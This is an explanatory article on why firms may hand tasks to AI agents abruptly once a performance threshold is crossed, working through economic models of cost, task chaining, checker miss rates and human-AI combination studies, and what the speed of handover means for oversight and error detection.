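# Abrupt handover of tasks from people to AI agents, and its consequences for safety

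## What does it mean to hand a task over at a threshold?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's database, to carry out a task over many steps with limited human direction. In a handover, an agent takes over a task and people stop doing it. Handovers could be gradual, with a little more work moving to agents each year as they improve. They could also be abrupt, with an employer keeping people on a task through years of improvement, then moving all of it within months once the agent passes that employer's performance threshold. The threshold is the level of quality, reliability and cost at which the employer prefers the agent to a person. The speed of a handover matters for safety because the people who do a task are often the ones who notice when it goes wrong, and because supervising a machine is a separate job that takes time to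 learn.

### Jones's three series

Andy Jones, one of the first researchers at the AI company Anthropic, compares three histories in his essay *Horses* (December 2025) to argue that the handover of tasks to AI can be sudden.

In a passage reprinted in Conffab's *Horses* (2025), Jones writes, "Progress in engines was steady. Equivalence to horses was sudden." Steam engines appeared around 1700 and improved by about 20% a decade for two centuries, but for the first 120 years this made no difference to horses. Then, between 1930 and 1950, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared.

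By his account, chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year from 1985 onwards. (The gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results, so a player rated 200 points higher should score about 76%.) A grandmaster who could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 would lose 90% ten years later.

The third history is Jones's own. In 2024 he and other long-serving staff answered about 4,000 technical questions a month from new hires. That December, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, Jones was getting 80% fewer questions, and Claude was answering about 30,000 a month for what he estimates was a thousandth of his cost.

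Some of these numbers are exaggerated. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) gives US Department of Agriculture figures that imply a fall of about 70% from 1920 to 1950, which is fast but much slower than Jones claims. The chess figures are also slightly inconsistent. To go from winning 90% of games to losing 90%, a player has to drop about 760 Elo points relative to the opponent, which at 50 points a year takes fifteen years rather than ten. The starting point also looks late, because in July 2000 the program Deep Junior scored 4½ out of 9 against a field of strong grandmasters in Dortmund.

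How suddenly AI seems to have overtaken people at chess depends mostly on the starting point. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that programs took about 49 years to go from the level of a human beginner in 1957 to a rating above any human's in 2006. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* finds that AI has usually needed decades to cross the human range in other skills too, and that the clear exceptions are narrow or easy problems. "Human level" is therefore a wide range. But an employer compares the agent with the particular people who do the work now, and they may occupy only a small part of that range, as Jones's grandmaster does.

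The question-answering series is the closest of the three to the subject of AI agents, but it is also the weakest evidence. It covers one kind of task at the company that makes the AI, and Jones gives no figures on how good the answers were. Conffab describes his chart as showing a gradual decline in questions answered by people and a much sharper rise in questions answered by AI from October 2024. The number of questions grew about sevenfold as the task moved to Claude. Most of what Claude was answering by mid-2025 can't have been work taken from Jones and his colleagues, since they had only ever handled 4,000 questions a month.

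### Three curves

"Progress" and "equivalence" belong to different graphs. The first plots what the AI can do, such as its success rate on a task at each date. The second plots the share of a single employer's cases assigned to the AI. People often confuse both with the adoption curve, which plots the share of all possible users who have switched.

In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) present an economic model of how a firm divides tasks between people and AI. They stress that a system may be able to do a task and still be the worse choice once the firm has counted the full cost of deploying it and the consequences of its failures. They also treat a task's exposure to AI, a firm's adoption of AI, the reassignment of the task and any change in employment as separate stages, so evidence about one can't be used as evidence about the next.

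A made-up example shows how steady improvement can lead to an abrupt handover. A firm settles customers' billing disputes, all of about the same difficulty. A person costs $10 a case and gets 2% of cases wrong, and each wrong decision costs the firm $100, so the full cost of a case is $10 + 0.02 × $100 = $12. An agent costs $1 a case. Its error rate starts at 20% and falls by one percentage point every month. With an error rate of *e*, the agent's full cost is $1 + $100*e*, which is below $12 once *e* is below 11%. The firm keeps all the cases with people through the ninth month, when the two options tie, and moves them all to the agent in the tenth.

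In the same example, three other firms have the same staff costs and the same agent, but lose $60, $200 and $1,000 per error. They switch in months 4, 14 and 18, respectively.

| Month | Agent's error rate | Agent's full cost per case at the $100 firm (a person costs $12) | Share of cases the $100 firm gives the agent | Firms that have switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | $21 | 0% | 0 of 4 |
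| 5 | 15% | $16 | 0% | 1 of 4 |
| 10 | 10% | $11 | 100% | 2 of 4 |
| 14 | 6% | $7 | 100% | 3 of 4 |
| 18 | 2% | $3 | 100% | 4 of 4 |

Each of the four firms switches all at once, but fourteen months pass between the first switch and the last, so the adoption curve rises slowly. If all four had lost $100 per error, the curve would have jumped too. A slow adoption curve can therefore occur even when the cutover, the moment at which one firm or site switches, is abrupt in every workplace.

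The jump inside the firm depends on the strong assumptions that the cases are alike, switching is free, and the firm knows the agent's error rate. If disputes ranged from trivial to difficult, the firm would probably hand over the trivial ones first and the second curve would slope. In the model of Banerjee and colleagues, much as in the example, a single task goes wholly to whichever worker, human or AI, has the lowest risk-adjusted cost, unless there is a tie or a constraint such as a minimum human share.

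Keeping the curves separate also helps in interpreting evidence that AI progress is gradual. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to grade the output of 41 language models on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based work. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate of leading models rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025, and short and long tasks improved together. The team infers that workers are less likely to be blindsided and that governments have some time to adapt. I think the first inference must also assume that the work employers assign to AI follows what it can do. The agent in the example improved steadily, yet the staff would have seen no change in their workload until it vanished. Smooth progress does make the handover predictable, because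 anyone who knew the firm's threshold could have read the date off the capability curve months ahead.

### Tasks, augmentation and automation

A task here is a piece of work with a recognisable output that an employer could give to one worker or another, such as settling a dispute or answering a new hire's question. A job is a bundle of tasks. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) reject the idea that mass layoffs follow once AI capabilities reach a certain threshold. They divide software work into three layers: deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering something that people will answer for. They argue that agents have compressed the middle layer, while the other two still need engineers who understand the system. This is a serious objection to a threshold for jobs but a much weaker one to a threshold for tasks, since writing code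 is itself a task and they say agents have taken over a great deal of it.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed systems, identifies agents by their autonomy (operating with minimal human oversight and making consequential decisions) and their ability to pursue a broad objective by breaking it into smaller ones. In practice an agent also needs write access to a computer and some choice of tools. A system that reads a customer's account, issues the refund and closes the case would qualify, but a chatbot that drafts a reply for a clerk to send would not.

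*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest definitions of the ways people and AI share work. Its example is a data scientist's job with five steps: defining a business question, fetching data, building the analysis, drafting a report and presenting it. A step is manual if the person does it without AI, augmented if the person does it with AI help or checks the AI's output before anyone uses it, and automated if the AI does it and no person checks that step's output. If the AI fetches the data, runs the analysis and drafts the report, and the data scientist reads only the report, then the draft is augmented and the two steps before it are automated. Together the three steps form an AI chain, a run of consecutive AI steps in which a person checks only the last output. A job that looks thoroughly supervised can therefore include automated steps.

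A firm can therefore hand a task over to an AI agent while people keep checking the results. That counts as a handover, but the work remains augmented until people stop looking at each output. Jones's questions are hard to classify. The new hire reads every answer Claude gives, but she asked because she didn't know, so she may not be able to check it.

### What goes into the threshold

The billing example squeezed the threshold into a single error rate. Real employers have at least four things to weigh, and they interact.

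Quality is the most visible threshold, and two employers who set it at different levels could reasonably reach opposite decisions about the same agent. Across all the models and tasks that Mertens and colleagues tested, 60% of outputs met a minimally sufficient standard without edits, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better.

Reliability is different from average quality. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides it into consistency (whether the agent does the same thing when someone runs it twice), robustness (whether it copes when conditions change), predictability (whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail) and safety (how bad its failures are). An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and flags most of the other cases for a person is far more useful than one that succeeds equally often but fails without warning.

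The threshold also depends on the cost of failures, which average accuracy doesn't show. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that most failures of AI agents are benign and a few are catastrophic. Two agents might each get 500 cases wrong out of 10,000. The first agent's errors cost $100 apiece, or $5 per case handled. The second agent's cost $10 apiece, except for one in which it deletes a database at a cost of $500,000, which brings its average to about $50 per case. Their accuracy is identical, and a trial of a few hundred cases would probably miss the deletion and make the second agent look better. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) likewise notes that benefits build up over many successes, while the costs of failure come suddenly and are hard to reverse. It adds that one conspicuous failure can put users off an agent far more than its likelihood warrants. Banerjee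 and colleagues also count compliance and reputational risk. So the threshold depends partly on what a firm fears, and it can move overnight without any change in the agent.

The comparison between a person and an AI also includes price, but price isn't necessarily what delays a handover. According to Jones, Claude took over once it was good enough. It cost a thousandth as much as he did, so it presumably could have been much more expensive and still have taken over.

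Checking changes the threshold too. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) — *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026)

 models a worker who chooses how much effort to spend on verifying the AI's output, where more effort gives a better chance of catching an error and redoing the work. Suppose the billing firm pays a checker $2 a case, the checker catches half of the agent's errors, and staff redo those cases at the usual $12. The full cost becomes $3 + $56*e*, and the firm switches in month four instead of month ten. Good checking brings the handover forward, because it makes a weaker agent tolerable.

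Some organisations may prefer to set a fixed limit on errors instead of adding up costs. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) frames the problem as automating as large a share of tasks as possible while keeping the error rate among released answers below the organisation's tolerance. That error rate is hard to measure because someone competent has to judge a sample of the answers, which can take substantial effort for work such as mathematical proofs.

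### Speed as distinct from extent

Two firms can both end up with an agent doing all of a task, one after a weekend and the other after five years. Three things might depend on how a firm made this change as well as on the end result.

Oversight capacity is the amount of agent work that people can competently review, question and stop in a given time. It grows slowly because reviewers need training and experience, whereas an agent's output can multiply in weeks. If Jones and his colleagues could check an answer in a quarter of the time it took to write one, they could have checked 16,000 of Claude's 30,000 answers a month, but only by spending all the time they used to spend on questions on checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats human capacity to verify as the scarce quantity, and predicts that firms under economic pressure will deploy unverified work rather than wait for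 people to check it. A slower handover would give firms time to build oversight capacity, though they might not use that time to do so.

Error detection means noticing a mistake by any route, before or after it does harm. A reviewer, a colleague who handles the case later, or an angry customer may catch it. Many of these routes take time, and the speed of the handover determines how much work the agent does in the meantime. Suppose the billing firm handles 1,000 disputes a month and the agent has a fault that takes three months of complaints to discover. After an overnight cutover, the fault would affect 3,000 cases in that time. If the firm instead moved an extra 10% of cases to the agent each month, the fault would affect 600. But if the agent is already better than the staff, a gradual handover is worse, because the cases left with staff keep the higher human error rate.

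Institutional memory is what an organisation knows about its work through its people, records and routines. Part of it is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and have not written down. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that firing existing workers destroys the tacit knowledge that lets a firm operate AI well, and that natural turnover reaches the same headcount within a few years. A gradual reduction gives the people who know the work time to teach someone or write things down. But knowledge can also be lost while everyone keeps their job. Engineers at Anthropic report that they now take questions to Claude first that they used to ask colleagues, and some see fewer chances for mentoring as a result. One said, "More junior people don't come to me with questions as often."

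## Why can steady progress in AI lead a firm to switch all at once?

The billing firm kept every dispute with its staff through month nine and gave every dispute to the agent in month ten, even though the agent improved no faster that month than in any other. Economists have several explanations for why a real firm might do the same. The simplest involves only one task and two costs. The others concern work with several steps, where handing over one step affects whether handing over the next is profitable. A firm can then hand over several steps at once, including some that people still do better than the AI.

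### One task, two costs

Banerjee and colleagues give each worker, human or AI, a risk-adjusted cost of C + λR. C is the direct cost, R is the risk that comes with that worker, and λ is the weight the organisation puts on risk. For a person, R covers things like mistakes, absence and turnover. For an AI it is a weighted sum of reliability, compliance and reputational risk. If a firm moves a fraction δ of a task from a person to an AI, and primes mark the AI's cost and risk, the firm's total cost changes by

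δ × [(C′ + λR′) − (C + λR)].

The expression in square brackets does not depend on δ. If it is negative, each 1% of the work moved saves the same amount, so the firm has no reason to stop part-way. If it is positive, moving even the first 1% loses money. This result, the paper's Theorem 7, explains what happened in month ten. The agent had become $1 a case cheaper than the staff, so a firm with 1,000 disputes a month would save $100 by moving 100 of them and $1,000 by moving them all. Earlier improvements in the agent changed nothing because they had not made it cheaper than the staff.

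The result depends on costs being linear, meaning that each extra case costs the firm the same as the one before. Suppose instead that each agent error costs the billing firm $100 when the agent handles hardly any cases, rising steadily to $200 when it handles all of them, because angry customers start to share their experiences with each other. The firm would then give the agent 5% of cases in month ten, 60% in month fifteen and all of them in month seventeen. The agent and its rate of improvement are unchanged, but the handover now takes more than half a year.

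A one-off switching cost delays the jump but does not make it gradual. The model leaves out switching costs, although *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that adopting AI often takes substantial investment in managerial know-how, restructuring and process redesign. Say the billing firm must spend $60,000 to connect the agent to its accounts and rewrite its procedures, and wants to recover that within a year at the agent's current performance. It would wait until month fourteen, when the agent saves $5,000 a month, and then move every case. Switching costs would spread the handover out only if they rose with the pace of the change, as they would if the firm could retrain only a few people at a time.

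The handover would still be abrupt if a regulator required people to handle at least 20% of disputes. The agent's share would go from zero to 80% in month ten and stay there. Banerjee and colleagues prove more generally that when every person costs more than some available AI, the firm keeps exactly the human share that the rule requires.

The paper describes the jump as a property of the allocation rule, "not a forecast". That seems right, because Theorem 7 is close to a restatement of the assumption that every unit of work is alike, and few tasks are that uniform. The theorem is mainly useful for showing which departures from that assumption would slow a firm's switch to AI.

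### Steps that move together

Demirer and colleagues derive abrupt switches from a more detailed model of work. In it, a job is a sequence of steps, and the firm chooses whether to make each one manual, augmented or automated. The firm pays a flat subscription for the AI, so it compares these choices only by how much of people's time they take.

A person can do a step by hand or with AI, which is called an augmented step. Each attempt with AI takes time *t* to write the prompt and check the output, which may be shorter or longer than doing the step by hand. The AI succeeds with probability *q*, and if it fails, the person tries again. A success takes 1/*q* attempts on average, so the expected time for an augmented step is *t*/*q*. For example, an AI that succeeds half the time needs two rounds of prompting and checking on average.

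A person checks only the last output of an AI chain, so an attempt costs the last step's *t* however long the chain is, but it succeeds only if every step in it succeeds. Assuming that failures are independent, the expected time for a chain of *n* steps is

*t* of the last step ÷ (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ).

Adding a step to an AI agent's chain makes each attempt more likely to fail but doesn't add any checking per attempt. If a person does that step instead, it takes their time and may also split the chain into two parts that have to be checked separately.

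The paper's three-step example shows how much this can matter. The steps are unnamed, but they fit the data scientist's work of fetching data, analysing it and drafting a report, and the time units could be minutes.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check the AI once | Chance that the AI succeeds | Expected time with AI, checked separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
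| Analyse | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Draft | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the firm considers each step separately, people fetch and analyse and the AI drafts, which takes 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 minutes. If the AI does all three steps and a person checks only the draft, the expected time is 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 minutes. Switching to the second arrangement reduces human involvement from three points (doing two steps and checking the third) to one.

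The firm has handed over the analysis even though the AI fails at it 70% of the time and a person could do it in about half the time it takes to prompt and check the AI. It did so to save time on fetching the data. The AI can fetch data reliably, but checking the data takes as long as fetching it, so using AI for that step alone gains nothing. Putting the fetching inside a chain removes that check, and the analysis has to go into the chain too because it sits between the fetching and the draft. If the firm chained only the analysis and the draft, and a person fetched the data, the total would be 39.8 minutes, which is worse than 35.4.

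So most of the time saved comes from no longer checking the output that takes longest to check. This works only if a four-minute check of the draft reveals bad data that would take 25 minutes to find directly. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains might take longer to check, and say their argument still holds if the extra time is small enough. In this example, the chain takes less time than the step-by-step arrangement until the final check reaches about nine minutes. If the checker also had to go through the data properly, at 29 minutes an attempt, the chain would take 113 minutes and no firm would use it.

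The order of the steps also matters. Their paper describes four steps, two of which suit AI fairly well. Each of these two takes 8 minutes by hand or 6 minutes to prompt and check, and the AI succeeds 70% of the time. Handing over either one alone would take longer than doing it by hand, an average of 8.6 minutes (6 ÷ 0.7) including retries. If a harder step separates them, the firm uses no AI at all. If they are next to each other, the firm has the AI do both with a single prompt and check, which takes an average of 12.2 minutes (6 ÷ 0.7²) instead of 16 by hand. As the AI's success rate rises, the firm hands over an isolated step at 75%, but it hands over both steps of an adjacent pair at once at about 61%.

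### Returns that arrive late

Demirer and colleagues use the same model to show what happens as AI improves steadily. They consider only the analysis and the draft, and represent the general quality of AI with a single number, α. The AI succeeds at the draft with probability α and at the much harder analysis with probability α¹¹. Below α = 0.5, the firm uses no AI and each report takes 14 minutes. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, the AI writes the draft and a person checks it. Above about 0.92, the AI does both steps as a chain.

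While AI quality is below 0.5, improving it gains the firm nothing. Above that, each improvement helps, but by less and less, because the AI is doing one step that it already does fairly well. Another percentage point of quality saves about three seconds a report just before the second switch and about 80 seconds just after it. The paper connects this pattern to the "productivity J-curve", in which a new technology disappoints for years before firms reorganise around it, and suggests that the pattern helps explain why firms invest heavily in AI while the returns still look poor.

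The total staff time per report, however, stays at about 10.3 minutes across the switch, which is why the firm is willing to change. Before the switch, a person spends 6 minutes analysing data and 4.3 minutes prompting and checking. Afterwards, the person spends all 10.3 minutes prompting and checking. A manager who tracked only staff hours would therefore not notice that people had stopped doing the analysis.

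Most firms could not switch this cleanly. Like the model of Banerjee and colleagues, this one has no switching costs, and it assumes the firm knows every success rate exactly. A firm that had to discover those rates by trial would probably switch late, and might then have to reorganise for several improvements at once.

### What the data show about chains

To test three predictions, Demirer and colleagues needed to know which steps AI could do, which steps people used it for, and the order of the steps. They used human ratings to judge what AI could do, and Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude to see what people used it for. For the order, they used two sources. One was O\*NET, a US government database that divides more than 850 occupations into about 18,000 tasks. O\*NET doesn't list the tasks in order, so they asked a language model for a plausible one. The other was a catalogue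 of business processes with 13,482 steps in 525 groups, listed in the order that practitioners follow. The catalogue's order is more trustworthy, but its information on AI use is worse, because they had to match each step to the most similar O\*NET task.

The researchers first predicted that AI-executed steps would occur in runs, and they do. The average run is 1.45 steps long in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes, both longer than in datasets where the researchers shuffled the steps at random. But an average of 1.45 means that at least 55% of runs consist of a single step, and in the model a person checks the output of a lone AI step. Chains containing unchecked steps therefore seem to have been the exception.

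The model also implies that a step is more likely to go to AI if the steps beside it do. The team compared similar tasks in different occupations and found that AI was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to do a task when it also did a neighbouring one, after allowing for differences between groups of occupations or types of activity. Whether AI did a step two places away made no detectable difference. The business processes contained too few comparable steps for this test.

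Finally, work whose AI-suitable steps are scattered should use less AI than work where they are clustered. In the business processes, a one-standard-deviation increase in scatter was associated with a share of steps done by AI that was about 0.3 standard deviations lower. In the occupations, the estimates were small and indistinguishable from zero. The researchers attribute this to the order of tasks, which a language model estimated. That is plausible, since the test depends on getting the whole order right, but it leaves the result resting on the business processes, the dataset with the weaker labels.

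The researchers present all three results as associations, not causal effects. The measurements also miss what would matter most for a sudden handover. The data record whether AI did a step, but the tests don't distinguish steps that somebody checked from steps that nobody checked. The data are also a snapshot, so a firm that gradually added AI to one neighbouring step after another would produce the same clusters as a firm that reorganised overnight. The tests support the idea that adjacent steps go to AI together, but they don't show how fast this happens.

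### If the checker misses some mistakes

In the chaining model, a person who checks the last output always recognises a failure. The firm retries until the output is right, so it never releases a wrong one. This assumption matters more for a chain than for a single step, and the model's numbers are enough to calculate how much more.

Suppose that the checker accepts every good report and 5% of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 attempts by the three-step chain, 2,565 are good and 7,435 are bad. The checker accepts 372 of the bad ones, so 12.7% of the 2,937 accepted reports are wrong. If the AI only drafts, 9,000 of 10,000 attempts are good, the checker accepts 50 of the 1,000 bad ones, and about 0.6% of accepted reports contain an AI error. The checker is equally careful in both cases, but the chain produces far more bad work for the same person to catch, and each retry is another chance to miss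 something. If the checker misses 20% of bad reports, the error rates rise to 37% for the chain and 2.2% when the AI only drafts.

This comparison favours the older arrangement by assuming that people fetch and analyse without mistakes. If their errors spoiled 10% of reports, the older arrangement would have an error rate of 10.5% and the difference would be small. But if people are good at those steps, the firm won't see the loss of quality in its cost figures. A checker who misses some failures finishes sooner, so the chain's expected time falls from 15.6 minutes to 13.6. Once the firm counts the cost of errors, it should still choose the chain unless a bad report costs it more than about 180 minutes of staff time. Errors in many reports probably cost less than that, but an error in a payment or a prescription might cost more.

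A second check could greatly reduce errors, depending on where the firm puts it. Checking the analysis before the AI starts the draft adds only about one minute in total, but it lowers the error rate only from 12.7% to 11.6%, because most failures happen in the analysis and are still checked only once. If a second person instead rechecked each accepted report, and that person's oversights were unrelated to the first's, about 0.7% of reports would be wrong. Each report would then take roughly 20 minutes, still far less than 35.4 minutes. It is an empirical question whether people's oversights are ever that independent, and whether a human checker adds accuracy at all.

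The error rate also changes abruptly. The table below applies the same 5% miss rate to the two-step example as AI quality rises. The times come from the original model, which assumes a perfect checker. The error rates in the last column are additional calculations.

| AI quality (α) | Cheapest arrangement | Minutes doing the work | Minutes prompting and checking | Accepted reports with an AI error |
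|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | People do both steps | 14 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.55 | AI drafts | 6 | 7.3 | 3.9% |
| 0.75 | AI drafts | 6 | 5.3 | 1.6% |
| 0.90 | AI drafts | 6 | 4.4 | 0.6% |
| 0.93 | AI analyses and drafts | 0 | 9.6 | 6.5% |
| 0.99 | AI analyses and drafts | 0 | 4.5 | 0.6% |

The AI improves with every row, yet the share of wrong reports rises about twelvefold as α goes from 0.90 to 0.93, because the firm responds to the improvement by giving the AI a harder job. Errors then fall as the AI improves further. On these numbers, the dangerous period is just after the switch. A firm could avoid it by waiting until α reached 0.99, but the time savings it gave up would grow from under one minute per report at 0.93 to about five and a half minutes by 0.99.

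In the model, the firm can also redraw jobs over a longer period, with wages that depend on the skills each job requires. A chain requires only the skill to check its last step, because no one checks the steps before it. The firm can then save more on wages by hiring a checker who has never analysed data. This is harmless if the checker catches every error, but a real checker's miss rate may well depend on knowing how the analysis can go wrong.

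### Dividing a fixed amount of attention

Chaining depends on the order of the steps. Two other explanations would apply even if a worker could do the tasks in any order.

One explanation starts from the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that in an O-ring job, every task has to go well for the result to be acceptable. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model such a job by multiplying the qualities of its tasks together. The worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and has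 more time to understand the client's objectives and test a strategy.

Because of this, automating one task changes how much a firm gains by automating the next, so the firm may need to automate several tasks at once even if the machines improve smoothly. In an invented example, a worker divides one hour among three tasks, and the quality of each is the fraction of the hour spent on it. The product is worth $1,000 times the three qualities multiplied together. If the worker spends a third of the hour on each task, the product is worth $1,000 × ⅓ × ⅓ × ⅓, or about $37. A machine for any one task costs $100 per product.

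When the machines' quality is 0.48, one machine leaves the firm with $20 and two leave it with $30, so it buys none. At 0.49, one machine would leave it with only $22.50, but two would leave it with $40, so the firm goes from no machines to two. The worker now spends the whole hour on the remaining task, and an improvement in that task is worth more than twice as much as before. This is why Gans and Goldfarb find that partial automation can raise workers' income and think that averaging the exposure of separate tasks overstates how many people AI will displace.

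*Automation Enables Specialization* provides some evidence for the focus mechanism. It describes a field experiment that rotated supermarket cashiers between their usual job and one in which they only scanned purchases. Scanning productivity rose by more than 10% when they only scanned. In the invented example, focus tripled the quality of the worker's remaining task, and buying two machines together was worthwhile only because the effect was that large. If focus usually adds about 10%, it probably gives firms little reason to buy machines in bundles.

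### Learning one task by doing another

Philip Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* starts from the fact that employers usually hire people for jobs rather than single tasks. One reason may be that doing one task makes a person better at related ones. In a post reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026), he gives the example of someone who splits their time equally between writing and debugging code.

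Suppose a programmer spends four hours a day writing code and four hours debugging it. If an AI writes the code and debugging still takes four hours, the programmer saves half the day. But people are usually quicker at debugging code they wrote themselves. If the AI's code takes six hours to debug, the programmer saves only two hours. If it takes eight, the programmer saves no time and might as well keep writing code by hand, although the AI can do it. Once the AI can debug too, the programmer no longer needs to write the code in order to understand it, and the firm can hand over all eight hours of work.

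Here, the AI may get better at coding for years with no visible effect, until an improvement in its debugging leads the firm to hand coding over to it. Trammell expects automating the second half of a job to matter much more than automating the first, and the effect to be larger still if machines also learn from one task how to do another. *Data-Driven Automation*, by Farboodi, Koh and Xia, studies that kind of learning across a whole economy, where data from one task improves machines at others. It finds that automation can follow various paths in the short run, but that when the economy becomes fully automated, the process is always slow in the long run, which is compatible with a sudden switch inside a firm.

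These explanations make a handover harder to foresee than in the billing example, where anyone who knew the firm's costs could have predicted the date from the agent's error rate. A union that ranked the data scientist's steps by how well AI does each one would expect the firm to hand over the analysis last, because AI succeeds at it only 30% of the time. But in the chaining model, the firm hands over the analysis at the same time as the fetching, which AI does successfully 95% of the time.

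## When does keeping a human checker stop paying?

A firm that hands a task to an AI agent can still pay someone to check each result. The checker in the chaining examples could only help, because she never rejected good work, but a real checker sometimes overrules an agent that was right. Suppose she corrects 40% of the agent's wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. If the agent is right 80% of the time, she raises accuracy to 84%. If it is right 95% of the time, she lowers accuracy to about 92%, because she has fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil. At these rates, she stops improving accuracy once the agent is right about 89% of the time.

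### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, explain why even a conscientious person might make a good AI's answers worse. In their model, a person has to estimate an unknown quantity. The person and the AI have each seen some of a pool of equally informative clues, and each forms an estimate by averaging the clues they have seen. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person has also seen.

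The person then combines the two estimates as if they were independent, and so counts the shared clues twice. For example, a doctor might see a shadow on an X-ray and suspect pneumonia. If the AI reports pneumonia because of the same shadow, she may take the report as confirmation, although it tells her little new. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

Let τ_H and τ_A be the precision of the person's and the AI's information, which is proportional to the number of clues each has, and let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knew beforehand. The expected squared errors are:

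- person alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_H)
- AI alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_A)
- person with the AI's estimate: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

In the last line, 1/T is the error if the two estimates really were independent. The second term is the cost of the overlap. The AI alone beats the person with AI once τ_A exceeds an automation threshold:

τ_auto = [τ_H − 2λτ₀ + √((τ_H − 2λτ₀)² + 8λτ_H(τ₀ + τ_H))] ÷ 4λ.

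This threshold falls as the overlap grows. The paper's Proposition 5 then compares all three arrangements, and the result depends on whether the overlap is below or above

λ̄ = ½ + τ_H/(2(τ₀ + τ_H)).

With moderate overlap (λ < λ̄), the AI alone is best exactly when τ_A exceeds τ_auto, which is higher than τ_H here, so the AI has to be better than the person by some margin before the firm should remove her. With severe overlap (λ > λ̄), the AI alone is best as soon as τ_A exceeds τ_H, and the person with AI is never the best of the three options.

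The table applies these formulas to a person who has 100 clues and prior knowledge worth another 100, which puts λ̄ at 75%.

| Share of the AI's clues that the person already has | When the AI's estimate helps the person | When the AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | Always | Above 155 clues |
| 67% | Above 68 clues | Above 110 clues |
| 85% | Never | Above 100 clues |

The bottom row shows another reason for an abrupt handover. A firm in that position should have its staff work without AI until the AI is as good as they are, then give the AI all the work, with no period of augmentation in between. At 45% overlap, augmentation would be the best arrangement for a long stretch of AI progress.

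The threshold exists only because people fail to allow for overlap when they combine the evidence. At 45% overlap and 180 AI clues, the expected error is 0.357 for the AI alone and 0.375 for a person with the AI. If the person allowed for the overlap, the error would be 0.350. A person who always allowed for it would never make the result less accurate, though the model does not include her wages.

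Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. This conclusion also depends on the AI finding enough clues. If only a person at the bedside can observe much of the evidence, the AI might run out of new clues before it reaches the threshold.

### What happens when people see the AI's answer

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the standard evidence that combining people and AI can reduce accuracy. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. When the AI was better alone, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI. When the person was better alone, the combination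 did 0.46 standard deviations better than the person. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as a checker would.

One experiment in that collection used the same set-up for different tasks. People alone were right 55% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 73% for the AI alone and 69% for people working with the AI. People alone were right 81% of the time when identifying birds, compared with 73% for the AI and 90% for the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

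Results varied widely around these averages, and the overall loss was not stable over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023. Newer research has not confirmed that improvement. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. But only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so the second figure is based on a small part of the literature.

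A radiology experiment first released in 2023 comes closer to testing the double-counting explanation. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The diagnoses of five experienced specialists served as the standard. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. Showing them the clinical history did, which suggests that the radiologists had useful information the AI lacked.

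The radiologists' assessments moved about 18% closer to the AI's predictions, which helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and hurt when it was unsure. The best-fitting explanation was that they treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, as in the model, and also gave it too little weight. Giving it too little weight would not by itself explain why the AI's predictions sometimes made their assessments worse.

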